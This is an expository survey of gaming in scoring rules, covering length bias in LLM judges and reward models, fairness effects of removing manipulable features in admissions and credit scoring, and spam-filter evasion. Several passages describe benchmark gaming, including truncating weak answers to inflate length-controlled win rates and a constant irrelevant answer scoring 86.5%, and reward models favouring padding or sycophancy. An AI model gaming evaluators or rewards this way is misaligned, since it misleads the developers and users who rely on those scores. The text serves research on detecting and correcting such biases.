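In real models, the correction reduced the effect of length but did not remove it. Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be as concise or as detailed as possible. Its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1 could still raise its length-controlled rate from 25.3% to 30.3% by giving more detail, compared with a rise from 15.7% to 24.4% before the correction. Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful.

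"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" checks agreement with people by comparing AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It also tests two simpler corrections for length. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's. Length balancing averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones.

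| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread across concise, standard and detailed prompts | Points gained by cutting answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The improvement from 0.94 to 0.98 has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

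The last column shows a way of gaming that the correction creates. If a developer cuts short a model's weak answers, those answers lose, and the regression attributes the losses to their length. In one test, GPT-4 answers altered in this way had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2% by shrinking the regression's weight on length, which hardly affected models whose answers had not been manipulated.

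The regression also needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, its win rate at equal length is extrapolated, because the data contain no equal-length comparisons for that model.

Controlling for length does not fix a judge's other weaknesses. According to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

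### Style control in public rankings

Human voters also respond to style. Chatbot Arena ranks models with a regression similar to AlpacaEval's, in which each model has a strength and the difference between two strengths predicts who wins the vote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to this regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature enters as a proportional difference,

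(A − B) / (A + B)

so 40 words against 20 counts as 0.33, but 520 against 500 as only 0.02.

In LMSYS's regression, length had a weight of 0.249, about eight times that of lists (0.031), which had the strongest effect of the formatting features. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. A ranking that controlled only for formatting would therefore count some of the effect of length as an effect of lists.

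With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. It is hard to say whether the new order was more accurate, because LMSYS had no better standard to check it against. AlpacaEval's designers could compare their ranking with human votes, but LMSYS was correcting the votes themselves. It acknowledged that long answers might also be better, and planned randomised trials to separate length from quality.

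The site, now called Arena, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control. Developers have a strong interest in these rankings. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

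### Reward models with a length component to discard

Correcting a ranking afterwards does not help if a model has already learned to pad its answers in training. *ODIN* therefore trains a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length, whose sum must predict which answer people preferred. A penalty during training pushes the length output to correlate with the number of words and discourages the quality output from doing so. Developers then discard the length output and use the quality output as the reward.

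The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while agreement with human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared answers of similar length from models trained with *ODIN* and models trained with an ordinary reward model plus a per-word penalty. They preferred the *ODIN* models' answers at all three lengths tested.

The near-zero correlation makes *ODIN* look more successful than it was. It still agreed with people on 82.4% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 45.4% of those where they preferred the shorter. These figures imply that it favoured the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people. The penalty applies to the correlation across answers to many different questions, which can be zero even if the longer of two answers to the same question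 usually gets the higher reward. This matters because a model in training is rewarded for finding better answers to the same question.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar problem in a later method, which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all questions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them were more biased than before.

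### Removing length from a trained reward model

A designer may also want to correct a reward model that someone else trained. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) do this in *One Bias After Another* by editing the numbers the model computes just before its final layer.

1. Collect short and long versions of correct answers to the same maths questions.
2. Record the model's internal numbers for each answer.
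3. Subtract the average for short answers from the average for long ones. The result is a direction that represents length.
4. For every new answer, remove whatever lies along that direction before calculating the reward.

Suppose a judge represents an answer with only two internal numbers, (3, 4). If length corresponds to the first number alone, the edit changes this to (0, 4).

Researchers tested five reward models on correct answers of about 171 words, incorrect answers of about 184 words, and correct answers padded to about 477 words. The oldest model favoured the padded answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to prevent this, were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was long. Editing the models reduced both biases. On a broader benchmark, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for the oldest model. For one of the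 newer models, it rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, because the edit removed a penalty on length.

Average accuracy on the same benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But when the reward models were used to choose the best of 64 answers to a maths question, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same technique reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty, but it failed for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. Lowering the reward for agreeing with users who were wrong always caused other problems, such as a lower reward for agreeing with users who were right. Agreement is often a sign of a correct answer, so the reward models represent agreement and correctness in similar ways.

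Reducing one bias can strengthen others. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, the model wrote shorter answers but became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. None of the 30 published studies of bias removal they reviewed had reported enough evidence to rule out such side effects.

### Finding biases that nobody has named

All these methods require the designer to know which feature to remove, but several methods from 2026 search for unknown biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model propose biases and refine them over repeated rounds. They found that a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Cleaning up the text before scoring would easily remove the first bias, but removing the second requires checking facts.

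*UNMASK* (2026) instead searches for features that distinguish the answers people chose from those they rejected. In a collection of human preferences, it found the known biases towards length and formatting, and also that headings distinguished chosen from rejected answers to questions about facts. This approach finds the biases in the data, before anyone trains a reward model on them.

In *RewardExplainer* (2026), researchers identified six suspected biases from only 50 pairs of answers, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. To reduce these biases, they created new training data for three reward models, which then did better on two tests of bias and about as well as before on a test of general ability. For LLM judges, which are often too expensive to retrain, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) recommends either warning the judge about a specific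 bias or asking it to criticise and revise its own verdict. Both methods worked better than a separately trained bias detector, but the warning can only cover biases that someone already knows about.

### When length reflects real quality

A long answer may be longer because it explains more, in which case removing length discards information. Xu and colleagues show that one cannot tell from a judge's comparisons alone whether this is the case. Suppose the verdicts imply a score of 3 for a detailed answer and 2 for a terse one. The detailed answer may really be better by one point, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add a point for detail. More comparisons would make both scores more precise but would not show which explanation is right. In 48 sets of real verdicts, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold provided no information on that question.

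AlpacaEval's regression produces an estimate because it gives each model a single level of quality rather than a separate level for each answer. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that, for instructions of equal difficulty, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

Whether a correction for length helps depends on whether that kind of assumption is true. Xu and colleagues tried corrections on several datasets:

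| Dataset | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, pairs where the worse answer looks better | Agreement with human labels | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | Agreement with human labels | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval, summaries rated by people | Share of the best answers found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar, answers ranked by GPT-4 | Share of the best answers found | 58% | 52% |

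The first row uses one of several sets of pairs that researchers built to mislead judges, so it exaggerates the benefit a designer should expect. The correction in that row also used human labels, which are not always available. In SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and removing length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 also gives more detailed answers higher scores, so the correction may have removed a bias that the two judges shared.

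In simulations, the correction typically stopped helping once the correlation between length and true quality reached about 0.45, though this point ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across set-ups.

Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to test whether a correction is needed. One is to write the same content in a terse and a detailed version and have the judge compare them. Since the quality is the same, any consistent preference is bias. If the judge picks the detailed version 73% of the time, regardless of order, detail adds one point on the regression's scale. This works only if the rewriting adds nothing useful, which is easier to ensure for a list of facts than for an explanation.

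The other is to collect a few trustworthy labels, from people or a stronger judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials. But even with 40 labels, only 59% of helpful corrections passed.

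## Who gains and who loses when a feature is removed

Removing a feature can lower a rule's average error and still harm one group of agents. The effect depends on how groups differ in how easily they can game the feature and in how much it reveals about them. Removal ends any advantage from gaming the feature. But if the feature was one of the few good sources of information about a group, removal makes the strongest members of that group harder to recognise.

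In the school example, the rule adds 0.2 marks for each book. Suppose half the applicants come from rich families, who each buy 50 books, and half from poor families, who cannot afford any. The purchases raise the rich children's predicted marks by 10. If the school subtracts the average inflation of 5 marks from everyone, its predictions are still 5 marks too high for rich children and are now 5 too low for poor ones, so the errors from manipulation favor rich children. Since inflation grows with the square of the weight, halving the weight would cut this gap from 10 marks to 2.5, and removing the feature would close it.

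### Groups that differ in gaming ability

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study rules that accept or reject agents from two groups. Any given change to a feature is at least as hard for members of the disadvantaged group as for members of the other group. The designer knows how hard changes are for each group but has to apply the same rule to everyone, for instance because the law forbids separate rules.

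When a book cost every family 0.04 units, the school's threshold of 150 books admitted exactly the children whose homes originally had more than 100. Suppose a book instead costs poor families 0.08 units, because the same sum of money matters more to them. A place is still worth 2 units more than a rejection, so rich families will buy up to 49 books and poor families up to 24.

| Threshold | Rich children get in if their home originally had | Poor children get in if their home originally had |
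|---|---|---|
| 150 | 101 books or more | 126 books or more |
| 137 | 88 books or more | 113 books or more |
| 125 | 76 books or more | 101 books or more |

No threshold classifies both groups correctly. At 150 the school rejects some poor children it wanted to admit, at 125 it accepts some rich children it did not want to admit, and in between it does both. Hu and colleagues prove that a designer who minimises errors will always choose a threshold from this range, whichever kind of error matters more. The rule therefore wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects only members of the disadvantaged group. The same holds for rules with several features if the cost of changing a feature is proportional to the size of the change.

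Braverman and Garg found that belonging to a minority can be a disadvantage in itself. In their example, two groups are equally qualified but have different manipulation costs, and the designer picks the threshold with the fewest errors overall. That threshold suits the larger group, so the rule is less accurate for the smaller one, even if the smaller group finds gaming easier. Adding the right amount of random noise to the feature made the rule equally accurate for both groups, and it can also reduce errors overall. Removing the feature would also treat the groups alike, but the designer would lose all the information in it.

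### A subsidy that leaves both groups worse off

A designer could instead help the disadvantaged group with its costs, for example by paying for test preparation, but Hu and colleagues show that this can backfire. In their example, each agent has a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and acceptance is worth 1 unit. Members of the advantaged group qualify at 0.4 and members of the disadvantaged group at 0.3, because the example assumes that past disadvantage has lowered their scores. The designer chooses the threshold and the share of the disadvantaged group's costs to pay, so as to minimise the combined loss from errors and payments. The last two rows below follow from the example's cost functions.

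| | No subsidy | Designer pays 44% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Advantaged agents wrongly accepted | Those from 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
| Disadvantaged agents wrongly rejected | None | Those from 0.3 to 0.348 |
| Share of all agents misjudged | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Cost to a disadvantaged agent who starts at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The subsidy helps disadvantaged agents reach a higher threshold, so the designer can raise it. An agent who starts at 0.35 then pays twice as much as before, even after the subsidy, and some qualified agents lose their places. Advantaged agents have to reach the higher threshold without help, so only the designer gains.

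The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common, although the paper gives two more examples. The stricter threshold causes the harm, so a designer can avoid it by offering the subsidy without tightening the threshold.

Hu and colleagues also prove that in some cases both groups and the designer would be better off if nobody could manipulate the feature. This result supports verifying the feature more than removing it, because the designer in that comparison still sees every agent's true feature. If there is only one feature, removing it would leave nothing to base a decision on.

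### What hardened rules cost qualified people

Rules that resist gaming can be expensive for qualified people. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures this as *social burden*, the average over qualified people of the least each would have to spend to be accepted. At the school's threshold of 150 books, a rich family with 120 has to spend 1.2 units on 30 more. A poor family with the same number would have to spend 2.4, which is more than the place is worth, so it gives up. Social burden counts the full 2.4 whether or not the family spends it.

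Milli and colleagues prove that when a designer makes a rule more accurate by raising its threshold to account for gaming, social burden always rises. If changing features is harder for one group than for the other by a fixed factor, the gap between the groups' burdens usually grows as the threshold rises, and never shrinks.

The difference can grow even when improving a score is equally hard for both groups, if qualified members of one group look less qualified on paper. Careless job applicants make grammatical errors, for instance, but so do careful applicants who are not native speakers. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 US credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain, a stricter loan threshold widens the gap in burden. The researchers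 assumed how hard a point is to gain instead of measuring it, so their result shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

The theorem is less informative about removing features, because it assumes that the effort or expense of a change depends only on how much it raises the predicted chance of a good outcome, whichever features the agent changes. The main reason to remove a feature is that it is unusually easy to game for the amount it adds to the prediction, and the assumption rules this out. Removing such a feature can spare qualified people a pointless expense. Milli and colleagues suggest that a university might stop requiring test scores, which can cost applicants hundreds of dollars, if the scores hardly improve its decisions.

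### Simple rules and hidden strengths

Removal also hides the strengths of disadvantaged people who do well on the removed feature. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) gives the example of a college that stops reading admission essays. Disadvantaged students may write fewer excellent essays on average because their schools had less money, but those who do write one can no longer show it to the college.

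In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, a designer ranks applicants and admits those at the top. A *simple* rule groups applicants by only some of their features and scores everyone in a group by the group's average quality. Removing a feature produces a rule of this kind. They judge a rule by its efficiency, meaning the average quality of the people admitted, and its equity, meaning the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. They prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both measures, however many people the designer admits, and better on both for at least one number of admissions.

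The theorem assumes the following:

- Applicants with the same features are equally good, whichever group they belong to.
- The better a combination of features is, the larger the advantaged group's share of the people who have it.
- Every combination occurs in both groups.
- Different sets of applicants never have exactly the same average quality by coincidence.

The numbers below are adapted from an example in the paper. Each group has 100 applicants, and only those with both of two features are high quality.

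| Features | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 5 | High |
| First only | 20 | 15 | Low |
| Second only | 15 | 20 | Low |
| Neither | 5 | 60 | Low |

Suppose the designer removes the second feature and picks 50 people at random from the 100 who have the first. On average, 65% of those admitted are of high quality and 20% are disadvantaged. A better rule admits the five disadvantaged applicants with both features, then picks the other 45 at random from the remaining 95. This raises the average shares to 67% high quality and 24% disadvantaged.

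The better rule needs both the removed feature and group membership. Restoring the feature alone would lower the disadvantaged group's share of those admitted. If the designer admitted the 65 applicants with both features, all of them would be of high quality, but only 8% would be disadvantaged, compared with 20% if the designer picked 65 people by the first feature alone. The theorem shows that a designer who can use all the information, including group membership, can do better than removal on both quality and the disadvantaged group's share, though the law may forbid using group membership. It does not show that removal is worse for the disadvantaged group than keeping the feature.

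A second theorem in the paper concerns designers who care only about efficiency. In the example, they have no reason to consider group membership when they can see both features, but they gain one when the second feature is removed. Among applicants who have the first feature, 75% of the advantaged are of high quality but only 25% of the disadvantaged, so using group membership improves the prediction but hurts the disadvantaged. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, racial gaps in employer callbacks grew significantly after such policies took effect.

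Gaming weakens the argument against removal because it breaks the first assumption, that two children with the same recorded features are equally good on average. If rich families buy books and poor families do not, a count of 100 books is a better sign in a poor child's application than in a rich child's.

### Dropping test scores from admissions

Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, weigh the information in a feature against the number of people it excludes. In their model, applicants belong to two groups with the same distribution of skill, but the school cannot observe an applicant's skill directly. Each feature, such as grades, recommendation letters or a test score, equals skill plus random noise. The school knows how noisy each feature is for each group, estimates every applicant's skill and admits those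 with the highest estimates.

If one group's letters are less favourable than they should be, the school can correct for this by adding the average difference back. It cannot correct for noise. The precision of a feature is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. If skill has a variance of 1 and the precisions of a group's features add up to *P*, the school's estimates for that group have a variance of

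*P* / (1 + *P*)

When *P* is small, the estimates stay close to the average, and few members of the group reach a high threshold.

Suppose that grades and letters have a total precision of 3 for privileged students, whose high schools the university knows well, and 1 for disadvantaged students. The test has a precision of 2 for both groups. The groups are equally large, and the university has places for 10% of all students. With these invented numbers, the model gives the following results.

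| Policy | Disadvantaged share of those admitted | Average skill of those admitted, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 47% | 1.56 |
| Test required, all privileged and two-thirds of disadvantaged students can take it | 38% | 1.49 |
| Test required, 80% of privileged and 40% of disadvantaged students can take it | 32% | 1.35 |
| Test dropped | 39% | 1.39 |

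If everyone can take the test, dropping it makes the class less skilled and less diverse. If a third of disadvantaged students cannot take it, dropping it makes the class less skilled but very slightly more diverse. In the third case, dropping it makes the class more skilled and more diverse, because the university had been missing so many good students.

Garg and colleagues prove that when everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of those admitted from each group. The share of disadvantaged students among those admitted can still rise if the test was much more precise for privileged students. Even then, the most skilled disadvantaged students fall further behind the most skilled privileged students in their chances of admission.

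Students in the main model do not game the test. However, Garg and colleagues cite research by Espenshade and Radford in which 78% of high-income students used a test preparation service, compared with 8% of lower-income students. A university can subtract the average benefit of coaching if it is allowed to consider applicants' backgrounds. Otherwise, it is in the same position as the designer studied by Hu and colleagues. In one simulation by Garg and colleagues, dropping the test widened the gap in admission chances between groups at every skill level when the university took group membership into account. When it ignored group membership, dropping the test narrowed the gap for highly skilled students.

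One university's best policy can also depend on another's. Garg and colleagues simulated two universities when the test was expensive for students. The more popular university admitted its strongest class when both required the test. But the less popular one gained by dropping the test, because many students then settled for a university that did not require it. The more popular university then did better by dropping the test too, but still ended up with weaker students than if both had kept it.

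### Evidence from universities

Garg and colleagues quote two universities' findings on test scores. A University of California task force reported in 2020 that scores predicted success better for under-represented students than for others, and so helped campuses find the under-represented students most likely to do well. The university later stopped considering scores anyway, as part of a legal settlement. MIT restored its test requirement in 2022, saying that scores helped it identify disadvantaged students who had no access to advanced courses or other ways to show they were ready.

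Both statements fit the case where the test is precise and most good applicants can take it. But MIT was explaining its decision to restore the test, and its reasons do not show how the admitted classes changed afterwards.

Garg and colleagues also cite evidence that access to tests matters. Hyman (2016) found that for every ten poor students who scored as ready for college, another five would have done so but took neither of the main tests. After the University of California, Berkeley, dropped a test for graduate applicants, graduate applications rose by 19% overall, while those from under-represented minorities rose by 42% for doctorates and 82% for academic master's degrees. The pandemic may also have affected these figures, which count applications rather than admissions. Borghesan (2022) estimated that banning the SAT, one of the main tests, would slightly increase the number of low-income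 students but hardly change the number from under-represented minorities.

Dropping the test also gives more weight to the rest of the application. Alvero and colleagues (2021) found that the content of application essays was more strongly related to household income than SAT scores were. Essays are therefore a doubtful substitute if the aim is to reduce the advantages of wealth, although this finding does not prove that admissions officers give richer students' essays higher marks.

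A university can keep the information and reduce the barrier if everyone takes the test. Several US states now require public school students to take the SAT or ACT, and the states pay the fee. Unlike the subsidy in the example by Hu and colleagues, this money pays for information about students rather than a way to inflate their scores.

### Authorised-user accounts in credit scores

Credit scoring companies faced the same choice over authorised-user accounts, with a legal complication. In the early 1970s, many American women could not get credit because lenders reported couples' shared accounts under the husband's name alone. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and the Federal Reserve implemented it through Regulation B. If one spouse is an authorised user of the other's account, the lender must report the account for both. When the authorised user applies for credit,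 lenders must also consider the account's history if it is available.

America's Credit Unions' *Authorized Users on Credit Cards and Credit Reporting* notes that Regulation B does not appear to require lenders to report authorised users who are not spouses. Lenders generally report all authorised users anyway, without marking which are spouses, so scoring companies cannot separate spouses' accounts from those of children, friends and strangers. Scoring models therefore traditionally gave all these accounts full weight, which also helped parents who added their children to an account to give them a credit history.

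In 2007, companies began to sell access to strangers' accounts. The account holder receives part of the fee, and the account's entire history, including the years before the buyer joined, immediately appears on the buyer's record. Fair Isaac, the developer of FICO scores, had planned to ignore these accounts, but the warnings about spouses led it to reduce their weight instead. Its competitor VantageScore did remove them, according to a Federal Reserve study by Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), *Credit Where None is Due?*. Lenders, not scoring companies, must consider a spouse's accounts, which may explain how the two companies could treat the accounts differently in 2010.

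Avery and colleagues used 232,467 credit records from June 2003 and built a scoring model that imitates commercial ones. Its scores are percentiles, so a score of 25 means that a quarter of people score the same or lower. They first added an old, perfectly managed account with a $15,000 limit to every record to estimate what a buyer could gain. Separately, they removed all authorised-user accounts and refitted the model. The last column below covers only people who had such accounts.

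| People | Average change after adding a very good account | Average change after removal and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +6.9 | −0.30 |
| At most two accounts of their own | +19.4 | −5.21 |
| Oldest account of their own under two years old | +22.4 | −4.35 |

The people who could gain most by buying access belong to the groups that lose most when the feature is removed, because they have little else on their records. Buying access helps people with bad records much less. It moved 46.8% of subprime borrowers with at most two accounts into the near-prime category, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent missed payments.

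Removing the feature hardly affected overall accuracy. Avery and colleagues compared borrowers who later fell at least 90 days behind on a new account with those who paid on time. They measured accuracy as the largest difference, at any cut-off score, between the shares of the two groups scoring below it. Removal reduced this difference from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points. Accuracy generally fell more for people with few accounts or short credit histories.

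The effects on demographic groups were also small. Only 19.9% of black people had an authorised-user account, compared with more than a third of the whole sample, so fewer of them could lose points when the feature was removed. Authorised users lost no more than one point on average in any demographic group. Married women lost slightly more than married men but still had higher scores. They also had almost as many accounts of their own, with an average of 16.69 compared with 16.72 for married men, so the problem that Regulation B was meant to solve had largely disappeared among the people in the sample by 2003.

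However, the sample includes only people with at least one account of their own, so it leaves out some of those with the most to lose. A widow or student whose only account is someone else's might have no score after the feature is removed, and the study cannot show how many such people there are.

The records also date from before people began paying to be added to strangers' accounts. The study therefore estimates how much accuracy a lender loses by removing honest authorised-user accounts, but not how much it gains by removing bought ones. If the practice grew, authorised-user accounts would predict repayment less well, and removing them would reduce accuracy by less than the study estimates.

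Lenders could reduce the conflict by marking which authorised users are spouses. Scoring companies could then count only those authorised-user accounts, which would end most of the trade without weakening the protection for spouses. But young people whose parents had added them to an account would lose that history, and they often have little of their own.

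## How agents get around removal and detection

Removing a feature stops agents from gaming it, but they may look for another way to raise their score. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US colleges stopped requiring test scores. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) cites reports that demand for test preparation and its price then fell, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

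### Where the removed weight goes

When a designer removes a feature and refits the rule, least squares moves much of its weight to correlated features, which gives agents more reason to game them. Some settings in a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues show how serious this problem can be. The outcome depends on three features with weights of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Their manipulation costs are 1, 2 and 4 for half of the agents, while the other half can change every feature ten times as easily.

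Suppose the designer removes the first feature because it is the easiest to manipulate. The second feature has a correlation of 0.71 with the first, so refitting the rule to ungamed data raises the second feature's weight from 0.1 to 2.8. The third feature's weight changes from 0.1 to −2.3, because subtracting it cancels the part of the second feature that is mostly unrelated to the first. A skilled gamer now shifts the second feature by 10 × 2.8 / 2 = 14, which adds 39 to the score. The new rule's average squared error is 1.9 on ungamed data, but about 1,390 once agents respond. Predicting the average outcome for everyone would give an error of about 10.

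Removal can still work here if the designer accounts for gaming when choosing the other two weights. Weights of 0.6 and −0.03, with a corrected intercept, give an error of about 7.4.

### Spam filters that count fewer words

Agents can also switch to something the rule does not measure. For example, spam filters often use the words in an email as features. If a filter penalises "money", a spammer can write "cash" or "m0ney" instead, and readers will still understand.

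A filter that counts fewer words can be easier to evade. Suppose an email contains ten suspicious words and the filter blocks anything that scores more than 5. If all ten words have a weight of 1, the spammer has to replace five of them. If the filter counts only two of the words, with a weight of 5 each, replacing one is enough. The two filters may do equally well on past emails if the ten words usually appear together.

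Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, tested this with simulated spammers.

1. They ranked words by the difference between how often they appear in spam and in legitimate email, and kept the highest-ranked ones.
2. They trained a filter on those words.
3. For each spam email in the test data, a simulated spammer looked for a version that would get past the filter without straying too far from the original. The spammer had a limited number of attempts, and sent the original if none of them worked.
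4. They measured the filter's error on the resulting emails.

The experiments used between 5 and 1,000 words from a collection of Enron emails, between 5 and 500 from a second spam collection, and between 5 and 200 features from a set of internet advertisements. Each test was repeated with four types of classifier, and compared spammers who were penalized for every changed word with spammers who could swap equivalent words without penalty.

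Spam filters generally needed more features to reach their lowest error when spammers adapted than when they did not. Letting spammers swap words without penalty could strengthen this effect, and when much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error. However, these filters dropped the weakest predictors, not the words easiest to replace. The results therefore suggest that small feature sets are risky in general, but they do not show that removing the most manipulable features is a mistake. Removal stopped gaming in the Kenyan simulations because the remaining features were hard to change, whereas one word is usually about as easy to replace as another.

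Li and Vorobeychik proposed two remedies. The simpler one merges equivalent words, such as "money", "cash" and "m0ney", into a single feature. It often did much better on the Enron emails than two existing methods designed for adaptive spammers, but did relatively poorly on the second collection. The other chooses the filter's weights by anticipating how spammers will respond, with a penalty that removes words of little use. It had the lowest error in every comparison and kept more words when the spammers were allowed more attempts.

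Under their model, it may also help to rely on features that an attacker must preserve. An email that sells pills has to tell the reader how to buy them, so a spammer who removes that information gets past the filter but sells nothing. This follows from the model's assumption that changing important features is expensive, not from a separate experiment.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, choose features by both accuracy and resistance to evasion. For a fixed number of features, their method looks for the set with the highest value of

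accuracy + λ × average number of changes needed to evade the rule

The designer sets λ, the amount of accuracy to give up for one more required change. Each set of words is scored by its accuracy plus λ times the number of changes an attacker needs to evade it. Suppose one set gives 95% accuracy and can be evaded with one change, while another gives 93% and requires three. With λ at 0.02, the second set scores higher, 0.99 to 0.97. With λ at 0.005, the first scores higher, 0.955 to 0.945. The method adds or drops one feature at a time and simulates attacks on each candidate set. Zhang and colleagues tested it on spam and malicious PDF files and report that it can make rules harder to evade.

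Results for neural networks are mixed. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) tested networks that classified programs as malicious or not using only some of their features. When the researchers started with the least informative features, altered programs fooled networks with very few features more than 90% of the time and networks with more features 70.1% to 87.6% of the time. Keeping only the most informative features sometimes made evasion harder.

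### Retraining after each response

Many designers respond to gaming by periodically refitting the rule to new data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with the three features described above, assuming that agents respond fully to each new rule before the next refit.

| Rule | Weight on first feature | Weight on second | Weight on third | Error on the data it was fitted to | Error once in use |
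|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| 2nd | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| 3rd | 3.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| 4th | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| 1,001st | 3.54 | −0.52 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| 1,002nd | 0.30 | 2.60 | −2.16 | 1.57 | 1,101 |

Under the first rule, skilled gamers shift the first feature by about 30, which makes it almost useless for prediction. Refitting then removes nearly all of its weight, so the second rule is almost the same as if the designer had removed the feature. Agents respond by gaming the other two features instead. In the next round of data the first feature looks reliable again, so refitting restores its weight.

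In every round shown, a designer who looked only at the fit to the latest data would see an error below 2, but the error is at least 1,000 once agents respond. A rule that anticipates the response, with weights of 0.29, 0.50 and −0.01, has an error of 6.86 in use. Its error on ungamed data is 7.27, much higher than the first rule's.

The example is deliberately extreme. In the earlier single-feature example, refitting stabilized, and Björkegren and colleagues note that pooling data from all previous rounds can also dampen the swings. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the cost-aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule eventually did worse than one that was never retrained.

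Retraining can also be too slow. Li and Vorobeychik point out that spammers adapt quickly, while designers have to label many new emails before they can fit a new filter. If designers pay members of the public to label the emails, spammers may join in and corrupt the labels.

### Misleading the designer

Agents may change their behaviour if they expect a designer to study it. If participants in the Kenyan experiment had deliberately responded less to the payments than they could have, features would have seemed harder to manipulate than they were, and the cost-aware method would have given those features too much weight.

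In the earlier worked example, gamers shifted a feature by 4 times its weight, and the best weight was 0.42. If they had shifted it by only its weight while the designer was measuring, the designer would have chosen a weight of 0.77. Once they shifted it by the full 4 times its weight, the excess error would be 1.46, compared with 0.46 at the best weight and 1 if the feature were removed.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) suggest, as a remark rather than a finding, that agents who take part in many rounds might game less at first to mislead the designer. Holding back means giving up money or a better score now, and other agents share the later benefit, so a few large insurers would have more reason to do it than thousands of phone users. As a remedy, they point to earlier research on delaying the use of new data, which leaves impatient agents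 with less to gain by distorting it.

Agents can also distort the baseline. Kaur and colleagues' method and the method for detecting false reports of employment both rely on records from before anyone gamed the rule. In the earlier employment example, a gap in default rates that shrank from 20 percentage points to 16 implied that 20% of the reports were false. If 10% of the reports in the supposedly clean records had also been false, the gap there would have been 18 points, and the estimate would have been (18 − 16) / 18, or 11%, instead of 20%.

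Computer security researchers have experimentally studied the deliberate corruption of training data, which they call *poisoning*. *Man vs. Machine* (2014), for example, examines attacks on systems that detect malicious crowdsourcing, including attempts to poison their training data. The danger to credit scoring or Medicare is inferred from how the detection methods work.

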